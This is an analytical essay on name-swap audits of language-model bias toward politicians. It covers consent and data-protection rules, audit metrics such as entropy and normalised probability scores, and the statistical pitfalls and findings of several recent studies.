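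### Whether a named politician is a research subject

In the United States, the main rules on consent in research are in the Common Rule, a federal policy that applies mostly to studies that government agencies conduct or fund. It does not bind the two studies of politicians, which French researchers did with French public money, but it would matter to an American team that did the same work with a federal grant.

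The rule applies only if the work is research and involves a human subject. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A name-swap audit fits this definition because its purpose is to reach general conclusions about language models.

The same definition excludes some scholarly and journalistic work. The Social Security Administration's copy of the rule lists oral history, journalism, biography, literary criticism, legal research and historical scholarship. The exclusion covers only activities that focus directly on the specific individuals about whom they collect information. An auditor, unlike a biographer, uses a senator's name to study a model rather than the senator, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

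The audit therefore counts as research, but the politicians in it are very unlikely to be its human subjects. Stanford's guidance page *Human Subject* quotes the federal definition, which covers a living individual in two situations. In the first, the investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person. This does not apply, because name-swap researchers never contact the politicians. In the second, the investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information".

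A politician's name is identifiable, so the answer depends on whether it is "private". An older version of the definition, in a federal procurement rule reproduced by FindLaw, covers information that people provide for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public, such as a medical record. An elected politician's name, office and party are already public, so they don't fit that description.

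The word "generates" could arguably cover an audit, because an audit produces new material with a person's name attached. But a bias score describes the model's behaviour, and an invented sentence about undisclosed business ties reveals nothing about the politician's real finances. An ethics board would have more reason to object if a test led a model to disclose private facts it had memorised.

Using Hitler's and Stalin's names raises no difficulty under this rule because both men are dead. The CITI Program's *What Protections Apply to Deceased Individuals in Research?* explains that a human subject must be living, although other laws and institutional policies may still protect the dead.

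An American team could therefore probably run such an audit without the politicians' consent. The Common Rule is little help in deciding whether the team should ask them anyway, because it protects people from what researchers do to them or find out about them. Its definitions do not cover researchers who make things up about someone and give the result to a language model.

### European data protection law

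The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is more relevant to the two studies and uses a broader definition. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including public information such as a politician's name and party.

Article 9 bars organisations from processing information that reveals certain sensitive things, including political opinions, unless one of a list of exceptions applies. A table that labels each of 984 named people from far left to far right plainly reveals political opinions. One exception is the person's explicit consent, but researchers have two others to choose from.

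One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". A politician who stands for election under a party's name has clearly made that party membership public. The researchers' label, however, comes from Wikidata's description of the party, not from the politician. Marine Le Pen, for example, has publicly led her party for years but has long rejected the term "far right".

The EU's Court of Justice has read this exception narrowly. In 2024 it ruled on a complaint by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The court held that this did not entitle Meta, the owner of Facebook, to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. The ruling makes it risky to assume that once someone is public about a subject, all data about them on that subject may be used. However, the case concerned advertising rather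 than research, and a label based on a party's published programme is much closer to what the politician disclosed than Meta's other data was to what Schrems disclosed.

The other exception is for scientific research. It requires a basis in EU or national law, and the research must follow the safeguards in Article 89. Researchers should use no more personal data than they need. If they can achieve their purpose without identifying people, they must do so.

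A name-swap test has to use names, but Prabhakaran and colleagues showed in 2019 that a paper about one can leave most of them out. They chose controversial people, using a list based on how often users edited their Wikipedia pages, because models were more likely to have biases about them. In the chart of results, they obscured the names "due to their sensitive nature" and showed only each person's gender and type of career. Readers could still see that politicians' and actors' names raised toxicity scores more than musicians' and athletes' names did, but they could not check the individual results in the chart. The paper did name four pop singers and print their scores as an example.

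The GDPR also gives people some say without requiring researchers to get their consent first. Organisations that get personal data from a source other than the person it describes must normally inform that person. Researchers don't have to contact each person if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must still protect people's interests, for instance by publishing the information they would have sent. Under Article 21, people can object to the use of their data in research for reasons specific to their situation, unless the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. National law can limit this right. A politician who wanted to be removed from an audit could therefore object, but might not succeed.

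These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would define scientific research in the GDPR and add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems. A clearer definition would help universities more than the people on their lists. It would not resolve whether a sentence a researcher invents about a politician should be treated the same way as a fact the politician made public.

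### What the researchers' own field requires

Both studies of politicians appeared at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body in the field. Authors who submit through ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for these conferences, complete a checklist on responsible research. One question is whether they discussed the steps they took to find and protect information that "names or uniquely identifies individual people". If the nature of the research makes anonymisation impossible, they should explain why, which takes one sentence for a name-swap study.

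Another question on the checklist is whether and how the authors obtained consent from the people whose data they used. It appears under a heading about human annotators and participants, and its example concerns crowd-workers. The same part of the checklist has a question about protected information, such as political views, but that question is also about annotators. An author could reasonably decide that neither question applies to a politician whose name came from a database. Authors may also answer "No" to any question if they justify it properly.

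The ACL's reviewers are stricter when the people involved have not sought publicity. In one example from ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, researchers copy posts from a website and release them with usernames, without the consent of the users or the site's owners. The guidelines treat this as a breach of the ACL's code of ethics. But those users wrote the posts themselves, and the harm comes from exposing something real about them. Neither the checklist nor this example covers an audit of public figures, in which the people are well known and the statements about them are false.

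ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that completed checklists would appear with the papers at that conference and later ones, so readers can now see how authors answer. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 checklist responses and justifications. They found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work, which they describe as surface compliance.

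Elbouanani and colleagues considered the risks and included an ethics statement in both of their papers. In the 2025 study they write that they focus on systemic patterns "rather than individuals", to avoid reinforcing stereotypes or misinformation. Most of the analysis does this, but an appendix lists the people with the highest and lowest sentiment scores, including Le Pen and the British far-right politician Nick Griffin.

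The statement in the 2026 audit deals with privacy more directly. The researchers accept that political affiliation is generally private, but argue that they include only public figures, whose alignment is a matter of "public record and professional accountability". This is a good reason for recording someone's party, but it does not cover the test sentences, which have nothing to do with anyone's record. The researchers also discuss stigma, but their examples are countries such as North Korea and Syria, and companies in poorer countries. They conclude that the benefits of transparency outweigh the risks, without discussing the invented accusations or whether the politicians might object to them.

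### What auditors of face analysis did

The question of consent came up earlier for researchers who test face-analysis software, because they need photographs of real people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender-classification systems on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

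Buolamwini and Gebru chose parliamentarians because they were public figures whose photographs were available on government websites under permissive licences. They picked countries where women held a large share of the seats, which gave them a sample with nearly as many women as men, a balance that is harder to find in news archives. They did not ask the people pictured for consent or give them a say in how they were labelled. Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Elbouanani and colleagues also labelled public figures without asking them.

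The comparison with *Gender Shades* supports name-swap tests only up to a point. An official portrait is a true record that a parliament published for people to see. Testing software on it adds no new claim about the person, and *Gender Shades* reported results for groups. A name-swap researcher, however, attaches a real person's name to a made-up statement.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *Saving Face* (2020) that even well-intentioned audits of face analysis can harm the people they are supposed to protect. One tension they describe is between privacy and representation. A test set needs enough people from neglected groups to reveal that a system fails them, so those groups have to give up more of their privacy. In 2019, for example, IBM tried to respond to criticism of such failures by releasing a collection of about a million faces to make these systems fairer,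 but it took them from photographs on Flickr without asking the people shown.

Tests with names involve a similar tension. The 2026 audit includes few women on the right, and researchers would have to look further down the ranking to add more and make the sample fairer. These women would be less famous and have less power to answer back, and the tested models would be less likely to have information about them.

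Sony AI took the opposite approach with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it described in *Nature* in November 2025. FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to the use of their images, received payment and described their own characteristics, and they can withdraw later. FHIBE shows that a company can build a diverse test set with consent, which some researchers had considered impractical.

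Researchers who test names cannot simply copy Sony's approach. Sony could recruit any willing adult with the right characteristics, because a face-analysis system should work on strangers. A test of what models have learned about famous people must name those people, so researchers cannot replace someone like Trump with a volunteer.

### Whether politicians should be asked

One argument for using politicians' names without asking is that language models already process news about them without their permission. If a classifier misjudges coverage of one candidate, the candidate and the voters both have an interest in finding out. A name-swap test is one way to find out, and it would be odd to let a politician block an investigation into how a commercial product treats public debate. This is a better argument than the usual one, that people who seek public office accept public scrutiny. The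 usual argument is sound, but it fits these tests less well because they do not scrutinise the politician.

Asking for consent would also distort the sample. The five politicians with the lowest overall scores in the 2026 audit were Trump, Silvio Berlusconi, Le Pen, Vladimir Zhirinovsky and Viktor Yanukovych. If people like these refused to take part, the measured bias against the right would shrink even though the models had not changed. If they were keen to take part, as they might be because the results support complaints that AI systems are biased against them, the measured bias would grow. Researchers couldn't easily tell which had happened. They also couldn't ask Berlusconi or Zhirinovsky, who have died.

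But some of the people named are much less famous than others. Trump is on the same list as Piotr Grzymowicz, a former mayor of the Polish city of Olsztyn who is hardly a public figure outside Poland. Someone like Grzymowicz gains little from the test, because the models' answers seem to depend largely on his first name. The argument from scrutiny is even weaker for people who never sought attention. Politicians chose their careers, but a list based on press mentions or Wikipedia edits could easily include the victim of a notorious crime or a private citizen caught up in a scandal.

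The strongest objection, which applies even to the most powerful people, is that someone can accept criticism of their actions as part of public life without agreeing to appear in a sentence about secret business ties that a language model wrote on request. Defenders can reply that nobody reads these sentences as claims, since software fills them in by the million and gives them to a classifier. That is true during the test but less certain once the templates, names and scores are public. Whether anyone is then harmed is partly a question for defamation law.

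Requiring consent from every politician would therefore make the tests less accurate and would mainly protect those who need it least. Researchers could meet much of the objection without it. They could limit the list to people who hold or have sought national office, and drop anyone the tested models do not recognise. They could publish the list before the test, with an address for objections, and report how many people asked to leave and what positions they held, so that readers could judge the effect on the sample. They could also print individual scores only where the argument depends on them. An audit that took these steps would lose some of its 984 names, but it would have measured very little about many of the people dropped.

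## Swapping the names and scoring the difference

A name-swap test produces a grid of answers, with one row for each sentence and one column for each name. If the names make no difference, all the answers in a row are the same. Researchers measure departures from this in several ways, and a model can look biased on one measure but not on another.

### Shifts in a score

In 2019 Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed what they called perturbation sensitivity analysis, for models that return a number, such as a toxicity score. Let x be a comment containing "he" or "she", let xₙ be the same comment with the name n in place of the pronoun, and let f be the model's score. The method uses four measures:

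- ScoreSens(n) = the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments
- ScoreDev = the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across the names, averaged over all comments
- ScoreRange = the highest f(xₙ) minus the lowest, averaged over all comments
- LabelDist = 1 − (comments that the model labels toxic with both the pronoun and the name) / (comments that it labels toxic with at least one of them), averaged over all names

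ScoreSens measures the direction and size of one name's effect, while ScoreDev and ScoreRange measure the spread across all the names. LabelDist requires a threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Suppose a model labels ten comments toxic when they contain a pronoun. When a certain name replaces the pronoun, the model labels nine of those ten toxic, along with one other comment. Nine comments are toxic in both versions and eleven in at least one, so the distance for that name is 1 − 9/11, or about 0.18.

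On four collections of online comments, ScoreRange was between 0.10 and 0.12 for the toxicity model and between 0.36 and 0.42 for the sentiment model. The researchers concluded that the sentiment model was much more sensitive to names. Part of the difference arises because the sentiment scale was twice as long. Halving the sentiment figures to allow for this gives 0.18 to 0.21, which is still nearly twice the toxicity figures. ScoreRange also depends only on the two most extreme names for each comment and tends to grow with the number of names tested, so it is a poor basis for comparing studies that use different lists of names.

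The effect of a single name was usually small. On the Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by just over 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. But a small shift changes the label of any comment close to the threshold. LabelDist was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. The researchers took this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. Names generally had less effect on comments that already had high toxicity scores. This is an early sign that a test will find more bias if its sentences are ambiguous.

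### Counting the labels that change

A language model that classifies a sentence usually returns a word and not a score. For their 2025 study, Elbouanani and colleagues therefore measured how divided a model's answers were when only the name changed. They used entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same and highest when they are evenly split. For one sentence, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of names that receive "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The entropy is

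H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

where a label that no name receives adds nothing. The inconsistency of a model in one language is the average of H over all m sentences:

IC = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₘ) / m

If all 1,319 politicians get "positive", H is 0. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0.47 if 90% get "positive" and 10% get "neutral", and 1.58 if the three labels are equally common.

Entropy measures how inconsistent a model's labels are, but not which politicians they favour. A model that labelled every left-wing politician "positive" and every right-wing one "negative" would have the same entropy as one that assigned the same number of each label at random. Entropy also ignores the order of the labels, so a split between "positive" and "neutral" counts as much as one between "positive" and "negative". To find out who benefited, the researchers also calculated an average sentiment score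 for each politician and compared the averages by party position.

Combining the 450 news sentences with 1,319 names made 593,550 prompts for each model and language, or nearly 25 million answers across seven models and six languages. All 42 combinations of model and language showed some inconsistency. The models generally gave more positive labels to politicians from the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative labels to those from the right and far right. The gaps were wider in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

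They were also wider in larger models. In Arabic, Meta's Llama 3 showed a significant bias against far-right politicians in its version with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but not in its version with 8 billion. Cohere's Aya-Expanse showed clear biases in Arabic, Russian and Chinese, although it is smaller than the largest Llama and Qwen models. Its developers trained it largely on text translated from English and other languages with plenty of material, and the translations may have carried over English associations with politicians.

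One exception to the pattern is that, for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in Arabic, far-right politicians scored significantly higher than right-wing ones (p = 0.0074). The paper's table of significance tests for this model gives identical figures for English and Chinese, to four decimal places in every cell. This is almost certainly a copying error, which would mean one of the two sets of results is missing. The other models still show the overall pattern.

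The prompt may have affected at least one politician's score. It included nine worked examples with real names, and one of the three negative examples was about Marine Le Pen. A model had therefore already processed her name next to the label "negative" before it classified any sentence about her. Her average sentiment score was −0.28, among the lowest. The example cannot fully explain her low score, because Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the names in the worked examples with X for their 2026 audit, and Le Pen still came third from the bottom.

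### The control with invented names

The 2025 study's main evidence that politics caused the differences comes from replacing real names with invented ones. With real names, average sentiment scores ranged from −0.81 for Adolf Hitler to +0.14 for the Italian judge Giovanni Falcone, with Donald Trump at −0.23. With invented names, they ranged only from −0.057 to +0.036, and most of the gap between left and right disappeared. The invented names preserved gender, age and nationality, so the gap would have remained if the models had been responding only to those traits.

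Some differences remained. Women's invented names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and most of the ten highest-scoring names were women's. The list has more women from the left than from the right, so gender probably explains a little of the left's original advantage. Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower, and five of the ten lowest-scoring names had the first name Vladimir or Boris.

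The preference for women's names also appears outside politics. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models that run on a user's own computer to fill a gap in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose names that were less stereotypically male, and gender had a larger influence than age, popularity or race. But the preferences varied widely with the sentence, and choosing a name to fill a gap is not the same as judging its owner favourably.

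Invented names may also carry political associations. Shwartz and colleagues had the largest GPT-2 model continue the words "Donald is a" and measured how negative the results were. The average negativity score was 0.546 for "Donald" and 0.331 across all the names they tried. "Vladimir" and "Boris" could similarly bring associations with Putin, Johnson or Yeltsin into the control.

At least one of the invented names belongs to a real politician. Boris Gromov, whose name is among the ten lowest, was the last commander of the Soviet army in Afghanistan and later governor of the Moscow region. The researchers told GPT-4 to avoid real names, but the prompt's list of forbidden names included only those the model had already invented. Some of the bias left in the control may therefore be political, and if so, the study slightly understates the role of politics.

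Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, took more care with their controls. They gave each public figure up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one with a small misspelling and one unrelated. They dropped any control name that belonged to a notable person in Wikidata. They then asked three recent models whether they recognised each name. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still claimed to know a specific person for 19.9% of the unrelated names, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for 14.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 5.1%. Researchers who use an invented name as a neutral baseline would do well to check first whether the model claims to recognise it.

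### Scoring the probabilities

A model that answers "negative" has also given some probability to "neutral" and "positive", and a name can change these probabilities without changing the answer. For the 2026 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues recorded the probability of every permitted label. They gave each label a weight, with higher weights for more favourable labels. In the sentiment task "positive" has a weight of 3, "neutral" 2 and "negative" 1. For a person e and a template t, the expected score is the sum of each label's weight times its probability:

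s(e, t) = Σ weight(label) × P(label | e, t)

They then compared this with the scores of all the other names in the same template. If μₜ is the average of those scores and σₜ their standard deviation, the normalised score is

δ(e, t) = (s(e, t) − μₜ) / σₜ

A person's score for a task is the average of δ over all its templates, and the overall score is the average over the four tasks.

A small example shows how this differs from inconsistency. Suppose a model classifies one sentence with three names in turn:

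| Name | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Predicted label | Expected score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | negative | 1.4 | −1.22 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | negative | 1.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | negative | 1.8 | +1.22 |

A's expected score is 3 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.70 = 1.4. The average of the three expected scores is 1.6 and their standard deviation is about 0.163, so A's normalised score is (1.4 − 1.6) / 0.163, or about −1.22. The most probable label is "negative" for all three, so H is 0 and the inconsistency measure shows no bias.

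Whether the label or the probability matters depends on the use. A press-monitoring tool that records only the label would treat A, B and C alike. A tool that ranks politicians by the probability of negative coverage would rank A well above C.

Inconsistency can also exaggerate a difference. If one name gets probabilities of 0.10, 0.46 and 0.44 and another gets 0.10, 0.44 and 0.46, their expected scores are almost the same, at 1.66 and 1.64. But the first name gets the label "neutral" and the second gets "negative", so the entropy is 1, the maximum for two names.

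The normalised score has a similar weakness, because it divides by each template's own spread. If the expected scores in the example had been 1.598, 1.600 and 1.602, the normalised scores would still have been −1.22, 0 and +1.22, even though the differences between the names would be a hundred times smaller. A template on which names hardly matter therefore counts as much as one on which they matter a great deal. However, the division lets the researchers combine tasks with three labels and tasks with four. Publishing the expected scores or the share of changed labels beside the normalised scores would show readers how large the effects are.

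The division also removes the size of the effect on each template, so the average over templates mainly reflects how stable the model's ranking of the names is. If the order is the same on every template, each person's normalised scores all have the same sign and their average is far from zero, but if the order changes from one template to the next, the scores cancel out.

The score also depends on the weights. In the policy-intent task, "public good" has a weight of 3, "populism" 2 and "lobbying" 1. If a politician's name changes a model's answer from "lobbying" to "populism", the politician's score rises, although many people would not consider "populism" a compliment.

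### What the 2026 audit found about politicians

The researchers measure the size of the audit's gaps by party position and gender with Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. They call a d below 0.2 negligible and one of 0.8 or more large. The d was 0.961 for the left, centre-left and centre (+0.040) against the right and far right (−0.052), and 0.989 for women (+0.075) against men (−0.019).

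Both effects are large by this standard, but it compares people's average scores and is a poor guide to any single answer. A gap of 0.092 with a d of 0.961 implies that the standard deviation between politicians was only about 0.1, so most politicians' scores were close to zero after averaging over thousands of templates. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen politician from the left or centre would score higher than one from the right about three times in four. The gap between the groups is less than a tenth of the typical spread between names on a single template, so it would be hard to notice in any one classification.

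The effects for a few famous people were much stronger. Trump scored −0.87, about nine times the standard deviation between politicians, and Silvio Berlusconi scored −0.63. Jacinda Ardern scored +0.55 and Alexei Navalny +0.50. Trump alone cannot explain the difference between left and right, since removing him from the 269 politicians on the right and far right would change their average by only about 0.003.

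The comparison leaves out the far left and the centre-right, and the results depend on the task. On policy intent, far-right politicians averaged −0.131 against +0.017 for everyone else, because the models more often associated them with populism and lobbying. On leadership, they scored slightly higher than the others (+0.017 against −0.003). For the far right, the leadership result is an exception to the ideological divide that the paper describes as present in every task.

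*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* swaps party names in parliamentary motions and supports the general finding. GPT-4o-mini was consistently more negative towards right-wing parties in all three parliaments. Smaller models varied more. The Norwegian model NorskGPT favoured the Socialist Left and was negative towards both the far-left Red Party and the Conservatives.

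The 2026 audit also compared languages, model sizes and kinds of training, apparently combining its results for politicians, countries and companies. For this it used the average size of the scores, ignoring whether they were positive or negative:

| Comparison | Average size of bias | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts / Russian / Chinese | 0.203 / 0.088 / 0.085 | not given |
| Larger / smaller models | 0.105 / 0.076 | 0.293 (small) |
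| Base / instruction-tuned models | 0.432 / 0.346 | 0.086 (negligible) |
| Prompts with / without worked examples | 0.092 / 0.074 | 0.184 (negligible) |

The scores are divided by the spread, so the first two rows may show only that the order of the names is more stable in English and in larger models. This assumes that the researchers calculated the spread separately for each model and language, as their definitions imply. The 2025 study, which did not divide by the spread, also found smaller gaps in Russian and Chinese and larger ones in bigger models. Together the two studies make a reasonable case for both findings, at least for models of that period.

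The finding on instruction tuning is much weaker. Instruction tuning takes a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and trains it further to follow requests. The paper's summary states that this training reduces bias, but the effect is negligible on the researchers' own scale. The paper also gives the same two figures, 0.432 and 0.346, both for this comparison and for how much the models' biases vary between languages, so at least one pair is probably a mistake. Another passage says the base models have weaker biases, which contradicts the summary. Only four of the sixteen models are base models, so the audit provides little other evidence to settle the matter.

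### Why the tests compare people and not answers

Each politician in the 2026 audit appears in 796,800 data points. All the answers about Trump reflect one reputation, and a million more would add information about him but not about other Republicans. Counting each answer as separate evidence of how models treat the right or the left is therefore a mistake, which statisticians call pseudoreplication.

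Elbouanani and colleagues averaged each politician's results into one score before running any tests, so the comparison of left and right is between 460 people and 269 people rather than between hundreds of millions of answers. By a rough calculation, a gap of 0.0002 between the two groups would be significant if the answers were tested separately, while a test on people requires about 0.015. The actual gap of 0.092 is well above both, but testing the answers separately could have produced statistically significant results for almost any way of dividing up the politicians.

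The researchers used the Mann-Whitney test to compare two groups of different people. It pairs each person in the first group with each person in the second and counts how often the person from the first group has the higher score, which should be about half the time if the groups are alike. When the same people appeared under two conditions, such as English and Chinese prompts, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on how each person's score changed. Neither test assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which is sensible when a few people have scores as extreme as Trump's.

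The 2025 study also used the Mann-Whitney test to compare every pair of its eight political categories for every model and language. That makes 1,176 comparisons, so some would look significant by chance even if names had no effect. The main differences between left and far right are too large and too consistent to be due to chance, but a single surprising result, such as the one for GPT-4o-mini in Arabic, deserves less confidence.

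Testing by person still does not give 729 independent cases, because politicians from one party may share some associations, and little-known politicians with the same first name get very similar answers. It also does not account for the choice of sentences. Every politician appears in the same templates, and a different set might favour different people.

### Tests of more recent models

The sixteen models in the 2026 audit date from December 2023 to April 2025. All have openly available weights, and none is among the leading models at the end of 2026. The researchers left out commercial models such as GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Several tests from late 2026 use newer models, but none repeats the audit's comparison of hundreds of left-wing and right-wing politicians.

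In the closest study, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) collected 1,075 X posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and removed the leaders' and parties' names. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, respond to each post in the role of various imaginary citizens. Each post appeared once without an author and once under the name of each leader, the Socialist Pedro Sánchez, the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right party Vox. The model had to support the post (+1), reject it (−1) or remain neutral (0).

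Sánchez's and Feijóo's names each lowered average support by 0.10 compared with the anonymous version, and Abascal's lowered it by 0.19. The normalised score compares the names only with each other, so it could not have shown that all three reduced support. Without the anonymous version, Sánchez and Feijóo would have appeared to benefit from their names.

The penalty also depended on the role. Citizens whom the model placed on the left penalised Sánchez least and Abascal most, while those on the right penalised Feijóo least and Sánchez most. This makes the overall figures harder to interpret as the model's own bias, since the researchers had asked it to imitate people with particular values. Some attributions were implausible. A post written on behalf of the government fits only Sánchez, and a simple keyword search found that 46% of the posts were unsuitable for at least one of the three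 names.

The design avoids two weaknesses of the larger audits. Before the experiment, Yeste and colleagues asked the model 20 times who each leader was, and it named the right party every time. It never recognised the invented names included as a check. Their margins of error also allow for the choice of both posts and imaginary citizens, so a few unusual posts are less likely to produce a misleading result.

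Wang and Song tested three commercial models from 2026 with the names of 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia, 123 of them politicians. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave those people the celebrities' names and asked the models to label each person's occupation, age and country using only the text. When the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for example by describing a plumber in Winnipeg, none of the models gave the celebrity's details. When the text left these details out, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that they could not tell. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases, but never did so when the text used an unrelated control name.

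This matters for the audits because their templates are supposed to contain enough evidence to determine the label. If newer models follow clear evidence as closely in political judgments as they do with facts such as a person's occupation, the same templates might now show less bias. But a name can influence a label such as "good leadership" more easily than one such as "plumber", so the result for facts may not apply to political judgments.

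Wang and Song also tested judgments by having the models rate job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based on notes that mentioned only hobbies. A famous name raised the average rating by 0.28 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1.08, and by 0.22 in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 4.70. It made no difference in Claude Sonnet 5.5, which gave almost every applicant a 5. Claude's result shows that it would not rank people on such thin evidence, but not that it would be fair if it did. Gemini also gave nearly everyone the same rating, so dividing its increase by the spread of its ratings would probably make the effect look very large.

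Before collecting the data, the researchers set aside 695 of the 995 public figures. They looked for patterns in the other 300 and settled on their predictions before testing them on the larger group. The increase for Gemini replicated. For Luna, it fell from 0.36 in the first group to 0.15 in the second and was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Like the 2026 audit, the analysis treated each famous person and the matching control names as one unit.

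An average difference close to zero can hide larger differences in opposite directions on individual documents. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. Two of the filenames contained ordinary names, "Sergey" and "Chen", and each model rated every version 152 times. On average, Gemini gave the "Chen" version 0.05 points less than the "Sergey" version, but it gave "Chen" 0.24 points more on a sample exam answer and 0.35 points less on a book extract. Claude's average difference was also 0.05, and its differences on individual documents ranged from +0.22 to −0.28.

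These names do not belong to public figures, and four documents are too few to estimate how common such reversals are. But both studies of politicians average their scores over hundreds or thousands of sentences, so reversals could cancel out there too. A politician with a score of zero might get the same treatment as everyone else on every sentence, or might gain on stories about the economy and lose as much on stories about corruption. Anyone using a model to monitor coverage of one subject would need separate results for that subject.

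## When a name should change the answer

Name-swap tests count any change in the answer as a fault. But when Prabhakaran and colleagues introduced their version in 2019, they acknowledged that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores, because the meaning depends on the name. They argued that trends across a varied collection of comments would still reveal a model's biases. That is reasonable if such sentences are rare, but the researchers didn't report how many there were.

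In these two sentences the name describes somebody else. The same problem can arise in later tests, where the politicians named are themselves the target. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) took online comments and replaced the word for one social group with the word for another. Their toxicity classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%, which is plainly wrong. But "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score those two differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that forcing their scores to be equal can harm the more vulnerable group.

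They trained a classifier with a penalty for scoring swapped versions differently, and it missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. One researcher judged that in 27 of these, the right answer depended on which group the comment named. The new classifier caught 20 comments that the original had missed, but none were of this kind. Another method replaced every group word with the same marker. Both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then scored 0.61, so the classifier treated the groups equally but called both harmless sentences toxic.

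Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put the requirement formally. Let Z be something that should not affect the answer, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

The mathematics does not determine what belongs in Z. One of their examples is a model that predicts a film's rating from a review and changes its prediction when "Hugh Grant" replaces "Adam Sandler". They leave the analyst to decide, for each use, whether this dependence is a fault. For a sentence about a politician, the decision depends on whether the sentence determines the answer, leaves it open or fits only some of the people on the list.

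### What the sentence settles and what it leaves open

A sentence reporting that a court convicted X of taking bribes describes misconduct, whoever X is. If a model answers otherwise when X is an admired politician, its answer isn't based on the text.

The result for Adolf Hitler in the 2025 study by Elbouanani and colleagues shows how far a person's reputation can override the content of a sentence. The study used equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative sentences. If these labels count as +1, 0 and −1, a model that labelled every sentence correctly would give each name an average of 0. Hitler's average was −0.81, so the models labelled at least 81% of the sentences about him negative when only a third were. A negative judgment of Hitler himself would be correct, but many of these labels were wrong because they were supposed to describe the sentences.

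Now suppose the sentence says only that X met a lobbyist in private before a vote, and the model must judge whether X did something wrong. What it knows about X is now evidence. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

Suppose such a report is three times as likely if the politician did something wrong as if they didn't. If the prior probability of misconduct is 50%, the report raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. If the prior is 80%, the odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%.

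| Evidence in the sentence | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1 to 1) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Weak (3 to 1) | 43% | 75% | 92% |
| Strong (300 to 1) | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

With weak evidence, a model that picks the likelier answer would clear the politician with the 20% prior and accuse the other two. A name-swap test would count this as bias, although the reasoning is correct. With strong evidence, the name hardly affects the answer.

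This fits the 2019 study by Prabhakaran and colleagues, in which names had a weaker effect on highly toxic comments. The correlation between a comment's original score and the size of the change was −0.48. The scale may explain part of this, since a comment that already scores 0.95 has little room to rise.

The argument holds only if the model's prior is accurate, and a prior learned from word associations reflects press attention as well as conduct. The model may also give the prior too much weight. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how far a text can change a model's answer about a person, place or other entity. Their susceptibility score is the average fall in uncertainty once the model has read the text:

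susceptibility = H(answer) − H(answer | text)

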